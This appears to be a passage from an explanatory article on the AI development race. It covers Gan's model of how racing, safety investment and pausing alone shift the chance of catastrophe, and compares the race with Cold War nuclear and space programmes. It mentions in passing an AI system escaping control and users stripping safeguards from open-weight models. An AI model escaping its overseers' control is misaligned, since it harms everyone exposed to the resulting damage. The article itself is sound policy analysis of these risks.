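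These figures are quite uncertain because they depend on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the race would take 18 months. The model therefore shows how strongly companies would have to want the prize for rivalry to explain that pace, but not that rivalry causes it. If the race took 36 months instead, a common rule would lengthen it to 84, and racing would be only about 2.3 times as fast.

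The audits in the accord might lead companies to put more into safety. If all three laboratories raised the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further, but the laboratories would respond by racing harder, raising the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

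The model also partly supports Anthropic's argument about pausing alone. If one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their capability share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, to 57%. That reduction is just over a quarter of what the common rule would achieve, but the model does not support the stronger claim that pausing alone would help nobody.

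All the laboratories in Gan's model start from the same position, so it cannot show whether one that is behind would take less care than one that is ahead. The model also takes the common rule as given, but real companies that agreed to slow down together might break competition law, and a company that secretly broke the agreement could still gain an advantage.

### Does the Cold War comparison hold?

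Critics of the nuclear analogy stress that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the economy, and that companies build much of it. Hatz lists further objections: AI is digital and hard to detect, it changes quickly, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

Most scholars in Hatz's review therefore call the whole competition a "technology race" rather than an arms race, though they agree that there could be an arms race in military uses of AI. Those who see common pressures point to features that do not depend on the hardware. One work in the review, by Barnhart, uses the space race to show how far governments will compete for prestige, and suggests that the United States and China may do the same over AI.

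The first claim applies somewhat differently to AI because companies build it. A company can lose customers or face a lawsuit after an accident, whereas nobody could sue the managers of Mayak. This should make companies more careful about harming their own customers, but it gives them less reason to prevent a disaster whose cost is far larger than any company could pay. Basu describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can profit if the company reaches that valuation, but everyone else would share the risks with them.

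The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is strongest against comparisons with the Moon race, which had a fixed goal. A company that releases the best model still has to release a better one a few months later, so leaders can never safely relax. AI is more like the arms race after 1949, when the Soviet Union had its first bomb but kept rushing work at the Mayak plant.

Hatz argues that failed nuclear policies can still be instructive, citing work by Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. China may likewise refuse any rule that preserves an American lead in AI, so an agreement is easier to imagine between evenly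 matched rivals than when one is ahead.

Sharing safety technology may also be hard. Hatz describes Ding's study of American attempts to help other countries secure their nuclear weapons. Simple ideas were easy to share, but complex systems required close technical work and trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. An AI company that wanted to help a rival isolate its agents properly might have to explain much about how its own agents work.

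### Shared harm, cheap copying and short leads

A failed Soviet rocket did not endanger astronauts in Florida, but an AI system that escaped control or helped someone make a biological weapon could hurt people everywhere. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, shared harm gives the leader an extra reason to hurry, because it wants to win before a careless laggard causes a disaster for both. Anthropic's fear that the least careful developers would set the pace is similar. Shared harm makes the claim about leaders more plausible for AI than it was for spaceflight. But Fudenberg and Koh found that it can also favour restraint if the leaders agree on how large the danger is.

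The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb and still needed four years and a huge new industry to build one. A developer with enough computing power can copy an AI technique much faster, and anyone can copy an open-weight model in hours. A developer that is behind but expects to copy the leader has less need to gamble on an untested method of its own.

But a developer can copy a capability without copying its safeguards. Users can remove many of the protections from an open-weight model after they download it, and the developer cannot recall it if testers later find a serious fault. A trailing developer that releases open weights therefore gives up a safety margin that companies with closed models keep. Openness also has benefits, since outsiders can examine the model and find its faults. In Gan's model of the race, complete and immediate openness removes the reason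 to race, though real releases come late and leave out some of the research.

A company with a short lead is under pressure to spend less time on testing. If it is three months ahead, a month of government review uses up a third of its lead, and the 90 days in the earlier draft of Trump's order would have used all of it. In 1961 von Braun's extra Redstone test delayed the American programme by weeks, when weeks could decide who was first. AI companies face the same choice between more testing and an earlier launch with every major release.

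In Gan's fitted model, a laboratory three months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would win the prize about 38.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% if all three were level. Spending those three months on safety would therefore lower its chance of winning by only about five percentage points. A lead can be worth much more if early customers stay or if a strong model speeds up work on the next one.

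A leader with a short lead is also less likely to have time to make its systems safe after racing ahead. In another work that Hatz reviews, Ord notes that Soviet spies got through even the security at Los Alamos. He argues that AI secrets would leak at a similar rate, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have very little time for safety research at the end. If he is right, developers have to do the safety work while they are racing, whether they are ahead or behind.
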